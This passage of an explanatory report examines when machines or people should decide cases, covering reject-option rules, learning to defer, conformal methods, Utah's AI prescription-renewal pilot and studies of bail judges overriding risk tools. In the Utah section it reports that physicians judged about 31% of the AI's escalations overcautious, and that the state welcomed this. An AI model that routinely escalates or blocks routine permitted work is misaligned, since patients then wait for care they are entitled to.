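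This is a problem because the threshold formula requires the harm of each error to be fixed before the decision, but here the decision can change the harms. Suppose the student is choosing between computing and nursing, and thinks wrongly choosing either would be equally bad. She should then choose computing if the probability that it suits her is above 50%. After ten years as a programmer, she might think that missing a good life in computing would have been four times as bad as choosing it wrongly, which would put the threshold at 20%. After ten years as a nurse, she might think the reverse, which would put it at 80%. More data about other students would not show which of these judgments is right.

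Ji worries that a system can present one career path as the best match, so that a student follows it without facing the choice as her own. Ji calls this the illusion of opting. The paper is a philosophical argument, and it does not measure how often this happens or whether AI systems cause it more often than people do. Ji acknowledges that parents and teachers also steer students towards careers. Ji thinks AI is different because it can turn a vague, changeable hope into a fixed plan too quickly, but an insistent parent can do that too.

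People may still have a personal standard where there is no common one. In *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling*, Sim, Foong and colleagues (2026) asked 15 people to train an AI agent, built on the 2024 language model GPT-4o, to decide for them whether doctors should try to restart their heart. The participants considered five scenarios, ranging from a treatable infection to the last weeks of life, and agreed with the agent 86.7% of the time. Sim and colleagues note that relatives and other human proxies misrepresent patients' wishes in about a third of cases. These figures don't show that the agent would do better than a relative, because they come from different studies and the participants had just told the agent what they wanted.

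Agreement is also a limited test because the participants were imagining an illness. A man who expects that he could not bear being confined to bed may find, once he is, that he wants to go on living. Neither he nor his family can know this in advance. A hospital could measure how accurately a system reports his stated wishes, and might delegate that task if the system did it better than his relatives. But the hospital could not show in the same way that either the system or the man makes the better choice about his life. The case for leaving the choice to him has to rest on something other than accuracy, such as the fact that it is his life.

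## Rules for dividing cases between machine and person

A clinic's tool may be almost always right about patients with very low or very high scores but often wrong about those in between. If the clinic wants the tool to decide only the clear cases, it needs a rule for choosing which cases to defer to a doctor before anyone knows whether the tool's answer is right.

### The reject option

The standard rule comes from the engineer C. K. Chow, whose *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (1970) deals with pattern-recognition systems, such as machines that read printed characters. The machine can either name a character or pass it to a person. Passing it on avoids a possible mistake but takes up the person's time. Under Chow's rule, the machine should pass a character on whenever the expected loss from its best answer is greater than the loss from passing it on.

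Suppose, as in the earlier clinic example, that an unnecessary treatment does 1 unit of harm and a missed illness does 30. Treating a patient whose probability of illness is p then has an expected loss of 1 − p, and not treating has one of 30p. If a doctor's review costs 0.5 and the doctor never makes a mistake, the machine should pass the patient on when both losses are above 0.5:

30p > 0.5 and 1 − p > 0.5.

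This is true when p is between 1.7% and 50%. If the doctor sometimes errs, the clinic has to add the expected loss from her mistakes to the cost of the review. If that loss is 0.3, the total is 0.8, and the range shrinks to between 2.7% and 20%.

| Probability of illness | Expected loss of the machine's best answer | Who decides if a review costs 0.5 | Who decides if a review costs 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
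| 1% | 0.3 (don't treat) | Machine | Machine |
| 2% | 0.6 (don't treat) | Doctor | Machine |
| 10% | 0.9 (treat) | Doctor | Doctor |
| 30% | 0.7 (treat) | Doctor | Machine |
| 60% | 0.4 (treat) | Machine | Machine |

The machine would refer a patient with a 30% chance of illness to the perfect doctor but not to the fallible one. Rather than refer him to the fallible doctor, it would treat him, even though he is probably healthy. Treating ten such patients would result in seven unnecessary treatments on average, a loss of 7, whereas ten reviews by the fallible doctor would result in a loss of 8.

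The machine's expected loss is highest at the treatment threshold of 3.2%, where it is about 0.97. If the total loss from a review is greater than that, the machine should decide every case, however uncertain the case is. This can happen in an emergency, because that total includes any harm from waiting for the doctor.

If a clinic has too few doctors to review everyone in the band, it can raise the cost of a review in the formula until the doctors have time for every deferred patient. If the doctor's expected loss is about the same for everyone, the patients who still get a review will be those for whom the machine's expected loss is highest.

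The rule relies on the machine's probabilities. If a patient has an illness that did not exist when the developers trained the tool, the tool may give her a 1% chance of being ill and not refer her case to a person. Designers can add conditions that send a case to a person whatever its score, but these help only with dangers that somebody has anticipated. In a prescription-renewal pilot in Utah with a company called Legion, the system must call in a clinician if it detects suicidality, pregnancy, severe adverse effects or signs of mania, according to the Utah Department of Commerce.

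### Learning to defer

The worked example uses the same expected loss for the doctor in every case. In practice, a doctor may be much better than the machine at some kinds of cases and worse at others. Suppose a hospital has 200 scans of two types, and its radiologist has time to read 100 of them.

| | Errors if the machine decides | Errors if the radiologist decides |
|---|---|---|
| 100 scans of type A | 20 | 30 |
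| 100 scans of type B | 10 | 2 |

The machine's uncertainty is higher for type A, so a rule based only on that uncertainty would send type A scans to the radiologist. She would make 30 errors on them and the machine would make 10 on type B, for a total of 40, compared with 30 if the machine read every scan. Sending her type B instead would reduce the total to 22, with 20 errors by the machine and 2 by her.

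*Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2018) introduced learning to defer, a method for finding the better division of cases between machine and person. Developers need past cases for which they know the facts, the right answer and what the person decided. During training, the system can either answer each case or defer it. If it answers wrongly, its score drops. If it defers, its score drops for the review itself and for any mistake the person made on that case. Training can make the system less accurate on cases it will defer if this makes it more accurate on those it keeps.

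Suitable records can be hard to find, as they are for bail decisions. A system also learns the strengths and weaknesses of particular people at a particular time. If the radiologist retires, the hospital may keep sending type B scans to a successor who is bad at reading them. Even if she stays, her error rate may change because she now reads only the scans the machine passes on.

### What conformal methods guarantee

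Another approach is to have the machine list possible answers and pass the case to a person when the list contains more than one. Conformal methods, which the computer scientist Vladimir Vovk and colleagues developed, set the length of the list so that it contains the right answer in a share of cases fixed in advance.

Suppose a clinic wants a tool's list of possible diagnoses to have at least a 90% chance of including the true one, and it has 99 past patients whose diagnoses it knows. For each of them, it calculates a score for how badly the true diagnosis fitted the tool's prediction, for example 1 minus the probability the tool gave that diagnosis. It sorts the 99 scores from best to worst fit and uses the 90th as a limit. For a new patient, it lists every diagnosis whose score is within the limit. If she comes from the same population as the past patients, the score of her true diagnosis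 is equally likely to take any of the 100 places among the scores. Her true diagnosis therefore has at least a 90% chance of being on the list.

This guarantee holds even if the tool's probabilities are badly calibrated, although a poor tool will produce long lists. But the guarantee is an average over all patients, and the cases that the machine decides alone may have a much higher error rate. Suppose the tool lists both "ill" and "healthy" for 600 of 1,000 patients. Those lists must contain the right answer. The other 400 patients get a single answer, which is wrong for 100 of them. The lists contain the right answer for 900 of the 1,000 patients, as guaranteed, but the machine is wrong in 25% of the cases it decides alone.

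The average can also hide a failure to detect illness, as when a tool labels everyone healthy. Developers can fix this by setting separate limits for ill and healthy patients, which guarantees the chosen rate for each group, but they need enough past cases of both. The guarantee may fail if the population changes, and it doesn't account for how harmful each kind of error is.

### Designing a machine for the cases it will get

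Sometimes a person chooses which cases to give the machine. For example, she might ask an AI agent to book a holiday flight but book her work trips herself. Greenwood, Levy and colleagues (2025), in *Designing Algorithmic Delegates*, studied how to design a machine for this arrangement. They call a machine a delegate if it acts without the person reviewing its choice. They found that the best delegate may not be the machine that would perform best alone.

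In one model, the person and the machine each have some of the facts about a case. When several cases look the same to the person, she has to keep them all or hand them all over. She hands them over if she expects the machine's decisions to have a lower average loss, where the loss is the square of a decision's distance from the right one.

Greenwood and colleagues use flight booking as an illustration; the numbers here are invented. The user knows whether a trip is business or personal, and the agent knows whether fares are about to fall or rise. All four combinations are equally common. For a personal trip, the user should pay at most $100 if fares are about to fall and $300 if they are about to rise. For a business trip, her employer's rules set the limit at $500 in either case.

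An agent that must handle every trip without knowing its purpose does best with a compromise between the limits that suit personal and business trips. It sets a limit of $300 when fares are about to fall and $400 when they are about to rise. Another agent could use $100 and $300 in the same two situations, which is perfect for personal trips but very bad for business trips. The table gives the average squared error, with prices in hundreds of dollars.

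| | Personal trips | Business trips | All trips |
|---|---|---|---|
| User alone | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Best agent working alone | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Best delegate | 0 | 10 | 5 |

The user does better than the first agent on both kinds of trip, so she would never use it and the average error would stay at 0.5. She would give the second agent all her personal trips and keep the business trips, which would reduce the average error to zero. Yet the second agent would score twice as badly as the first in a test on all trips.

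The tool with the best overall accuracy may not be the best choice for a hospital whose doctors would use it only for certain patients. But a specialised tool is safe only while people keep handling the cases it is bad at. If a user in a hurry lets an agent that specialises in other kinds of travel book a business trip, it will do much worse than a general agent would have done.

Greenwood and colleagues prove that finding the best delegate is computationally hard in general, though they find efficient methods for some simpler versions of the problem. Designers can observe which cases people hand over, retrain the machine on those, and repeat. In simulations, this often produced a good delegate but not always the best one.

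### Keeping the person's decision by default

Institutions such as central banks often run a statistical model and then adjust its forecast using expert judgement. *Statistical decision functions with judgment* (Manganelli, 2021), a European Central Bank working paper, instead proposes that the person decide first and a statistician then test whether the data justify changing the decision.

Suppose a hospital manager plans to have 100 beds ready for the winter. Past admissions suggest that 120 would be best, with a 90% confidence interval from 108 to 132. Because the manager's figure lies outside the interval, Manganelli's rule is to raise it, but only to 108, the nearest edge. If the hospital had fewer records and the interval ran from 95 to 145, it would include 100, and the hospital should keep the manager's figure.

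The manager also has to choose α, the maximum chance of wrongly overturning a decision that was the best available. In this example it is 10%. If α is 0%, the manager's decision always stands. If it is 100%, the hospital ignores the manager and uses the statistical estimate of 120. Manganelli expects policymakers to prefer low values, though not 0%.

In his example, an investor divides her money between cash and a European share index. Based on 392 months of prices, the best estimate is that she should put 19% of her money in shares. If she had decided to buy no shares and set α at 10%, the rule would keep her decision, because the data do not provide enough evidence against it.

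This protects bad human decisions as well as good ones from being overturned on weak evidence, and when data are scarce, almost any decision will survive the test. If a formula usually predicts better than the people using it, as in many of the studies Grove and colleagues collected, favouring the person could cause more errors. The method also assumes that the statistical model is correct, and its second step works only for decisions that can change by degrees. A court could test whether there is enough evidence to overturn a judge's decision to detain someone, but it couldn't move the decision partway towards release.

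### Utah's prescription-renewal pilot

Utah is testing an AI system that also starts from a person's decision, because it can only renew a prescription that a clinician has already written and cannot change the dose or start a new drug. Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026) describes the pilot as the country's first state-approved programme in which an AI system can legally take part in renewal decisions. The state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, which can temporarily waive regulations so that companies can test AI, runs the pilot with Doctronic, a health technology company.

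The patient first proves her identity and photographs the label or bottle. The system checks a national pharmacy database for a more recent prescription, then asks about her condition, side effects, allergies and other medicines. If her answers fit clinical guidelines, it can recommend renewing the prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days. It passes the request to a physician if the database shows a different dose, if the information conflicts, or if the case looks complicated. Patients and pharmacists can also ask for a physician.

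Utah's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out three phases of review.

| Phase | Patients | What physicians review |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The first 250 | Every renewal, before it goes to the pharmacy |
| 2 | The next 1,000 | Every renewal, afterwards |
| 3 | Everyone after that | 5–10% of renewals each month |

In Phase 1, a physician approves each renewal, so the machine only advises. In Phase 2, a patient may be taking the medicine before anyone checks the decision. In Phase 3, nobody will check most of the renewals the system approves, so a lot depends on whether it refers the right cases to a person.

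Press accounts of these phases differ from the agreement. *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* (Becker's Hospital Review), citing Politico, reports that physicians review the first 250 prescriptions in each class of medication, but the agreement specifies 250 patients in total. According to *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* (Fierce Healthcare), the company will check only 10% of cases in the second phase. The agreement lets the Office's director change the plan in writing.

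Chow's rule is simpler here than in the clinic example, because the system either recommends renewal or passes the request to a person. It should renew alone only if the expected harm of a wrong renewal is less than the total burden of a review, which includes the risk that a patient runs out of blood-pressure tablets while waiting. If a wrong renewal is 200 times as bad as a review, the system should pass on any request where renewal has more than a 0.5% chance of being wrong.

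### Disagreement and error

In May 2026, the state published results from the first five months, which TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* summarises. The system recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physician agreed with 91% of those recommendations. It escalated the other 28% to a physician, who considered 69% of these escalations appropriate and the rest overcautious. At these rates, physicians would disagree with about 65 recommended renewals and 87 escalations per 1,000 requests.

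These 65 renewals are not necessarily errors, because the physicians wanted more information, such as laboratory results, and did not necessarily think that the patient should stop the drug. Fierce Healthcare reports that a second physician also reviewed these cases and usually disagreed with the first. In 97% of cases, at least one of the two thought that renewal was appropriate. But this procedure could only raise the rate of agreement, because the second physician saw only the cases that the first had questioned. A second review of the other 91% might have raised doubts about some of them.

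Two competent physicians can also disagree about the same patient. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the state's medical board, reports that reviewers agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with each other. An earlier company study, which Doctronic cites in its proposal for the pilot, compared its AI with clinicians in 500 urgent-care cases. The leading diagnoses differed in 19% of the cases, and expert reviewers judged the AI's performance better in 36.1% of those, so it would have been wrong to count every disagreement as a mistake by the AI.

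Agreement between the AI and a physician does not prove that a renewal was right either, because the physicians in the pilot judged each renewal on the information that the AI had gathered. If a patient did not mention a new kidney disease, both could make the same mistake. In a policy memorandum, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy (2026) lists information that might be in a full health record but not in the pharmacy database, including recent blood tests, a pregnancy and a hospital's decision to stop a drug. The physicians also worked for Doctronic, though the state has started an independent evaluation.

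Following what happened to the patients would provide better evidence. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, a status page from about three months into the pilot, says neither the company nor the public had reported any serious safety incidents. The company had rated the risk in the cases of disagreement as ranging from none to minor-to-moderate. The page also says there was not yet robust evidence of benefits.

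A physician who considers a review a minor inconvenience will accept more overcautious escalations than one whose patients wait weeks for an appointment. The state said that overcaution was welcome in a new system. Adam Oskowitz, a co-founder of Doctronic, told Fierce Healthcare that the company could tune the system to approve more renewals. The system would then approve doubtful requests that it had previously escalated, so the 91% agreement rate might no longer hold.

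### What 250 cases can show

Reviewing 250 patients is enough to detect a common problem. At a recommendation rate of 72%, the review would include about 180 recommended renewals. If 5% of recommendations were harmful and physicians recognised every harmful one, the chance of finding none among the 180 would be about one in 10,000.

Rare problems are much harder to exclude. By the 3/n rule, 180 recommendations without a harmful one would still be consistent with a harmful recommendation rate as high as about 1.7%. Adding the 1,000 patients from Phase 2 would increase the number of recommendations to about 900 and lower that limit to 0.33%.

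A total of 250 patients also provides little evidence about any particular drug. The agreement's list contains 192 entries in nine groups, ranging from vitamins to drugs that prevent blood clots. If only ten of the 250 patients had renewals of anti-clotting drugs, a perfect record on those ten would still be consistent with an error rate as high as 26%. The discrepancy with Becker's Hospital Review therefore matters. Reviewing 250 prescriptions in each group would lower that limit to 1.2% for every group, but would require 2,250 reviews.

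The published percentages are hard to interpret for a similar reason. The blog post *If it looks like a press release* criticizes the state's data sheet for omitting the number of cases behind them. If the results covered 250 requests, the 91% agreement rate would be consistent with a true rate between about 86% and 94%. The agreement also lists approval rates, agreement with physicians and successful transmission to pharmacies as benchmarks for Phase 1, but the list does not include the figures the system has to reach.

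Later phases will cover more patients but may reveal less about each one. Suppose the system issues 1,000 renewals in a month and ten are harmful. If physicians review a random 10% of the renewals, they have a 35% chance of seeing none of the ten. If they review 5%, the chance is 60%. The state can still learn how common errors are by combining random samples over many months, but the samples won't help most of the affected patients.

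### The medical board's objection

In a letter on 20 April 2026, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the programme immediately. The board argued that every refill requires a clinical reassessment to adjust the dose and check for side effects and new interactions. Without this, it warned, patients might stay on outdated treatment for months or years. It also complained that it had learned of the agreement only after the system was live.

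The state refused the next day. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) replied that the pilot was in Phase One, so a licensed physician was still approving every renewal before it reached a pharmacy. The AI also had to carry out the checks the board wanted, including checks for side effects, interactions and whether the drug was still working. The pilot would have to prove consistently safe before moving to the next phase, and the state could change or cancel it at any time.

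The reply is a good reason not to treat the pilot as an emergency in April, but it does not answer the objection to Phase 3, when most renewals will go out without a physician's approval. For that phase, the state has to show either that the AI's questions adequately replace a clinician's reassessment or that ordinary renewals involve little reassessment.

The policy memorandum of 6 May makes the second argument. It says that clinicians often approve renewals from a queue with little individual review, and that pharmacists in Utah can already give some emergency refills without a prescriber's approval. It also says that about 22% of adults in the state have no primary care provider, so requiring a full health record could exclude people who need the service. For patients who would otherwise go without their medicine, a system that makes some errors may still do less harm than no system.

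But the memorandum concedes that missing information matters most in long-term illness, which is what the pilot's patients have. It recommends that Doctronic encourage patients to share their health records or speak to a clinician, without making either compulsory. It also proposes removing flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeat, and asking patients about bleeding before each refill of three anti-clotting drugs. Patients taking the anti-clotting drugs would also need up-to-date laboratory results, and those taking chlorthalidone, a blood-pressure drug, would need a blood test. These requirements are hard to reconcile with the memorandum's claim that the list already excludes drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring, and they support the board's view that some renewals need more than a conversation.

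The American College of Physicians urged the board to oppose any move to autonomous renewals without independently validated evidence that they are safe and effective. However, ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026) reported on 6 July that Doctronic expected to move to fully automated refills soon. *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) reports that by October Utah also had pilots with Legion, Nolla and August AI.

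The May memorandum still describes Doctronic's pilot as under Phase 1 review. Seven months after the launch, Fierce Healthcare also reported that the pilot was in its first phase, with doctors checking the AI's work. By then, the pilot had produced no results on renewals sent to a pharmacy without a physician's approval.

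## Whether human review catches machine errors

In the first phase of Utah's pilot, a physician must approve every renewal before it reaches the pharmacy, to catch harmful ones. Such review helps only if the reviewer tends to reverse the machine's wrong decisions and leave the right ones alone.

Suppose a system makes 1,000 decisions about whether to treat a patient and gets 100 of them wrong. A doctor reviews all 1,000. She reverses 60 of the wrong decisions, but also 90 of the 900 right ones. Although she caught most of the system's mistakes, there are now 130 errors instead of 100, the 40 she missed plus the 90 she introduced.

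Let e be the system's error rate, c the share of its wrong decisions that the reviewer reverses, and s the share of its right decisions that she reverses. Review reduces the number of errors if

e × c > (1 − e) × s, which is the same as c/s > (1 − e)/e.

When a system gets 10% of its decisions wrong, review reduces the total number of errors only if the reviewer is more than nine times as likely to reverse a wrong decision as a right one. The doctor in the example is only six times as likely, because she reverses 60% of wrong decisions and 10% of right ones. The required ratio rises as the system becomes more accurate, reaching 99 to 1 at an error rate of 1%.

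Whether the doctor's review helps also depends on how much harm each error does. If a missed illness counts as 30 units of harm and an unnecessary treatment as one, and the 60 errors she corrected were missed illnesses while the 90 she introduced were unnecessary treatments, her review prevented 1,800 units of harm and caused 90. If the types of error were reversed, it prevented 60 units and caused 2,700. In both cases, the time she spent also counts against the review.

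### Judges who overrule a risk score

In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (2023), Angelova, Dobbie and Yang tested whether bail judges meet this standard. They studied 37,855 cases heard by 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic American city between October 2016 and March 2020. The city's tool scored each defendant from 1 to 6 on the risk of missing court and on the risk of a new arrest. It recommended detention for everyone who scored 6 on the risk of a new arrest, about 16% of cases. The judges overrode 12% of the recommendations to release and 54% of the recommendations to detain.

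A judge may override the tool because she disagrees about who is risky, or because she wants to release more or fewer people than the tool's designers did. To separate these reasons, Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with the tool at the judge's own release rate. If a judge released 85% of her defendants, they asked how many of the 85% with the lowest risk scores would have missed court or faced a new arrest. With the number of releases fixed, replacing a released person who would have one of these outcomes with a detained person who would not removes one false negative and one false positive. Whether the judge or the tool did better therefore does not depend on how anyone weighs the two kinds of error.

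The tool would have released some people whom the judge detained, so Angelova and colleagues were missing those people's outcomes, as in the New York study. They too relied on cases being assigned to judges more or less at random. In an invented example limited to defendants whom the tool would release, judges who release 80% of them see 12% miss court or get arrested again, and judges who release 90% see 13%. If this trend continues, a judge who released all of them would see 14%, which is the tool's result. Repeating the exercise for different cut-off scores gives the tool's result at each release rate. Many of the real judges released nearly everyone below a given cut-off, so the researchers seldom had to extrapolate far. Without extrapolating, they could have said only that between 0% and 98% of the judges did worse than the tool.

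Angelova and colleagues estimated that 90% of bail judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. The overrides raised the rate of missed hearings and new arrests by 2.4 percentage points on average, or about 300 extra incidents a year. The estimate hardly changed when the researchers counted only missed hearings or only new arrests, or when they weighted each type of incident by its cost to society. The version published in the *Review of Economic Studies* in 2025 gives the same 90%.

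They also estimated that 69% of the judges did worse than they would have done by choosing at random whom to release. That figure is much less certain, with a margin of error from roughly 42% to 97%, but another comparison also suggests that the judges chose poorly. Among the people they released, 15.9% missed court or faced a new arrest, compared with an estimated 14.7% if everybody had been released. The gap could be due to chance, but a court that detains about a sixth of its defendants should expect those it releases to behave clearly better than the whole group would.

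These judges generally decided from a written report before the hearing. The hearing usually lasted less than five minutes, and the prosecutor was almost never there. The study is therefore strong evidence about quick review on paper, which is probably how many institutions would review a machine's decisions. It is weaker evidence about a judge who listens to both sides at length.

### What the better judges did differently

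The remaining 10% of judges did better than the tool. Angelova and colleagues could not reliably identify them because the estimate for any one judge is too noisy. They instead grouped the judges who had at least a 90% probability of doing worse than the tool and compared them with the rest, so the "better" group probably includes some judges who did slightly worse than the tool.

The two groups overrode the tool about equally often, at the same levels of risk, and for defendants who were similar on the facts the tool used. Years of experience made no detectable difference. Former police officers were about 25 percentage points less likely to be in the better group, but this was the only clear result among eight characteristics, so it could easily be due to chance.

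The groups seem to have differed in how they used facts that the tool did not take into account. Angelova and colleagues checked this by training a model to predict each group's decisions from the tool's own inputs. The better judges outperformed the model of their own decisions, so the other information they considered helped them, while the other judges did worse than their model. These judges were harsher on defendants who had no telephone number or lived in another state, although neither fact predicts risk well, and more lenient when the report listed aggravating factors, which do predict risk. In a survey that 28 judges answered, the better ones gave more weight to mental health, drug use and money, and less to race.

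The worse judges also reacted to irrelevant events. After they heard the case of a person arrested for a serious violent crime while awaiting trial for something else, their release rate for unrelated defendants fell by 5.6 percentage points over the next four shifts. The better judges showed no detectable change.

Part of the better judges' advantage may have come from the release conditions they set rather than from spotting the tool's mistakes. They were more likely to order supervision or treatment for drug and alcohol problems, and less likely to require cash bail. If treatment kept some defendants out of trouble, these judges would have had better results even if they were no better at predicting who was risky. That would be a good reason to have them set release conditions, but not to have them check the tool's scores.

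### Experiments that combine people and AI

One city's judges could be unusual. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled experiments from many fields that measured the performance of people alone, AI alone, and the two together. Of 5,126 papers published between January 2020 and June 2023, 74 qualified, providing 370 comparisons from 106 experiments.

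Vaccaro and colleagues expressed each difference as Hedges' g, the gap between two average scores measured in standard deviations. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.23). An organisation that cared only about the measured outcome would on average have done better to use only the stronger of the two.

People working with an AI did better than either alone when people were the stronger of the two (g = 0.46), but worse than the AI alone when the AI was stronger (g = −0.54). One research team found both patterns using the same set-up for different tasks. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73%, and people with the AI's help 69%. In identifying birds, people were right 81% of the time, the AI 73%, and people with the AI's help 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people can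 tell when to trust the AI only if they are good at the task themselves.

The argument for delegation applies where the machine makes fewer errors than the person, but in those cases, giving the person the final decision tended to produce worse results than the machine alone. The person had the final decision in more than 95% of the systems studied. Most of the experiments measured accuracy or something similar, however, and Vaccaro and colleagues point out that a less accurate combination of person and machine may still be preferable if the person prevents rare but very serious mistakes.

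*Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that the loss disappeared when Vaccaro and colleagues looked only at the studies from 2022 and 2023, a sign that the problem might be fading. The loss returned in their update (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026, in *AutoAnalysis*), which covers generative AI and shares almost no studies with the first analysis.

| | 2024 analysis | 2026 analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Type of AI | Mostly not generative | Generative |
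| Papers | 74 | 420 |
| People with AI, compared with people alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| People with AI, compared with the better of the two | −0.23 | −0.35 |
| Comparisons behind the previous row | 370 | 171 |

In the 2024 analysis, explaining the AI's answers to people made no significant difference, but in the newer studies added by the update, people gained more from AI when its answers were explained. Combinations of people and AI also did better when they handled different parts of a task, which only three experiments in the 2024 analysis had tried. Neither finding proves cause and effect, because the experiments that divided the work, for example, may also have differed in other ways.

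AI agents found the papers for the update, read them and extracted the numbers. The researchers checked a sample of 30 papers at each stage, which they call a sanity check. Only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons included the AI's performance on its own, so the −0.35 estimate is based on a small and possibly unusual part of the literature. Still, two largely separate sets of studies, covering different kinds of AI, led to the same main conclusion.

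### Too much trust and too little

Psychologists use the term "automation bias" for the tendency to go along with a machine even when there is enough information to see that it is wrong. *Why it's hard for humans to have the final say over AI*, a *Financial Times* column in *The Straits Times*, describes an experiment at Volvo Cars in which almost 30% of people let a semi-autonomous car drive straight into an object on the road. A driver has only seconds to react, so the figure does not apply to a doctor reviewing a file, but the experiment shows that people can fail to intervene even when a machine's mistake is about to cause a crash.

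Algorithm aversion is the tendency to abandon a machine after seeing it make mistakes, even if it makes fewer mistakes than the alternative. In a series of experiments, Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey (2015) asked people to make forecasts, such as how well business students would do on their course. Participants then chose whether their bonus would depend on their own forecasts or a statistical model's. People who had watched the model forecast, and so had seen it err, were less likely to choose it, even when they had seen it outperform them.

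Regular users of any system with a known error rate can expect to see it make mistakes. If a tool is wrong 5% of the time and a clerk handles 20 of its cases a day, she can expect to see about one mistake a day. If she responds by distrusting the tool in general, she will reverse more of its right decisions along with the wrong ones. Warning reviewers about a machine's mistakes to counter automation bias could have the same effect.

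A reviewer who is uniformly biased for or against the algorithm adds little, because she needs to intervene in the right cases. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026) summarises a discouraging result from Sele and Chugunova, who found that people monitoring an algorithm were less likely to intervene on its least accurate recommendations.

### Recommendations and blame

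Reviewers may also go along with a machine because disagreeing is risky for them. A policy change in Kentucky offered an unusual chance to test this. Judges there already received a rating of low, moderate or high for each defendant's risk of missing court or being arrested again. In June 2011, the state began recommending that judges not require cash bail from defendants at low or moderate risk, but it did not change how it calculated the risk. If judges only wanted information, the recommendation should not have affected their decisions, because it added no information about the defendant.

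Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, compared low- and moderate-risk cases, which gained a lenient recommendation, with high-risk cases, which did not. Decisions not to require cash bail rose by 50% in the first group relative to the second. For defendants near the line between moderate and high risk, the increase was about 40%.

Not all of this was due to the recommendation, because the same policy also ordered judges to consider the predictions, which some may have been ignoring. Albright estimated that judges had already been using them in about 80% of cases. After adjusting for the remaining cases, she estimated that the recommendation alone made judges 30–40% more likely to waive cash bail in marginal cases, for example for 65 to 70 out of 100 people instead of 50. Lenient decisions rose by about 15 percentage points even for people on minor charges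 with no risk factors, whom any judge could see were low-risk.

Albright's explanation is that if a released defendant commits a crime, a lenient recommendation shifts some of the blame from the judge to whoever designed it. To see how this could change decisions under the threshold formula, suppose a judge, thinking partly of the headlines, treats a new crime as four times as bad as a needless stay in jail. She requires cash bail when the risk is above 20%. If a lenient recommendation halves the weight she gives to a new crime, the ratio falls to two to one and her threshold rises to 33%. She then releases more people, even though her estimates of their risk haven't changed.

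The same reasoning predicts that judges will be reluctant to release someone the tool recommends detaining, especially when the public is watching. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* reports that judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow detention recommendations just before the vote, then returned to normal shortly afterwards. Rates of missed hearings and new arrests barely changed, so public attention made judges follow the tool more often without noticeably improving their decisions.

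A high rate of agreement is therefore poor evidence that the reviewers have checked anything. Albright's figures do not show whether Kentucky's judges made better decisions as a result of the recommendation. If fear of blame had been pushing them to require bail too often, the recommendation may have corrected a human error. Its effect on the number of people in jail is also uncertain. The American Constitution Society (2018) concluded that reforms based on risk tools in Kentucky and Virginia had little or no effect on incarceration, and that judges varied enormously in how closely they followed the tools. Requiring cash bail less often does not reduce the jail population if the defendants would have paid it.

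### Admissions officers and two disagreeing models

Experts do not always follow automated advice. Lee and colleagues ran an experiment during 2022 admissions at a selective American university. The university gave its admissions officers a score from 1 to 10 for each applicant, based on how likely the university was to admit someone similar. The researchers built two models that were about equally accurate but had learned from slightly different past data. The models gave different scores to 73% of the 19,545 applicants. For each applicant, the officers saw one model's score, chosen at random.

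The officers saw only one score for each applicant and did not know which model had produced it. The experiment tested whether an arbitrary choice between two defensible models would affect who got in. Where the models disagreed, showing the higher score instead of the lower one raised the probability of admission by 0.42 percentage points, which is small enough to be due to chance.

Lee and colleagues conclude that the officers' decisions were largely unaffected by which score they saw. That may be a little strong, because the data are consistent with an effect of up to about 1.1 percentage points. Only about 4% of these applicants got in, so an effect that large would raise an applicant's chances by roughly a quarter, enough to matter to the applicant.

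The result also does not show whether the officers catch errors. An officer who never looked at the scores would be unaffected by a bad one, but would also get no benefit from a good one. Admissions has no agreed right answer to check decisions against. The experiment does show that experts can avoid being swayed by a score, and the contrast with Kentucky suggests why. The university's officers received a rough signal with no recommendation attached. They also had essays and references to read, and they routinely rejected applicants with high scores, since nearly everyone is rejected.

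### Requiring oversight and testing it

Many governments have responded to worries about algorithms by requiring a person to oversee them. Ben Green, in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), surveyed 41 such policies and argued that they can do harm. He cites evidence that people are bad at the oversight these policies require. If the overseer cannot correct the algorithm, the requirement protects nobody but still makes the system look safe. An agency can then adopt a tool it could not otherwise have defended, and the vendor and the agency can blame the overseer when something goes wrong.

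The first premise has good support in the bail data and in the two meta-analyses. The second is a claim about politics and is harder to test. An agency might have adopted the same tool without an overseer, in which case the requirement did not legitimise anything. But the worry fits public debate, where officials often answer questions about a system's error rate by saying that a human makes the final decision. That does not answer the question unless they also know how often the human reverses the system's wrong decisions and how often its right ones.

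Poor review may be improvable, and there is some evidence that review already works in some places. The most direct example comes from the child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff see a risk score when they decide which calls to refer for investigation. According to Lee and colleagues, a study by Maria De-Arteaga and colleagues found that staff were less likely to follow the tool when the score it displayed was a wrong estimate of the risk, even though overriding it sometimes required a supervisor's approval. Cheng and colleagues, studying the same tool there, found that staff reduced the gap between the shares of Black and white children referred for investigation to 9%, from the 20% that the algorithm alone would have produced. This reduction in disparity does not show that the staff's decisions were more accurate.

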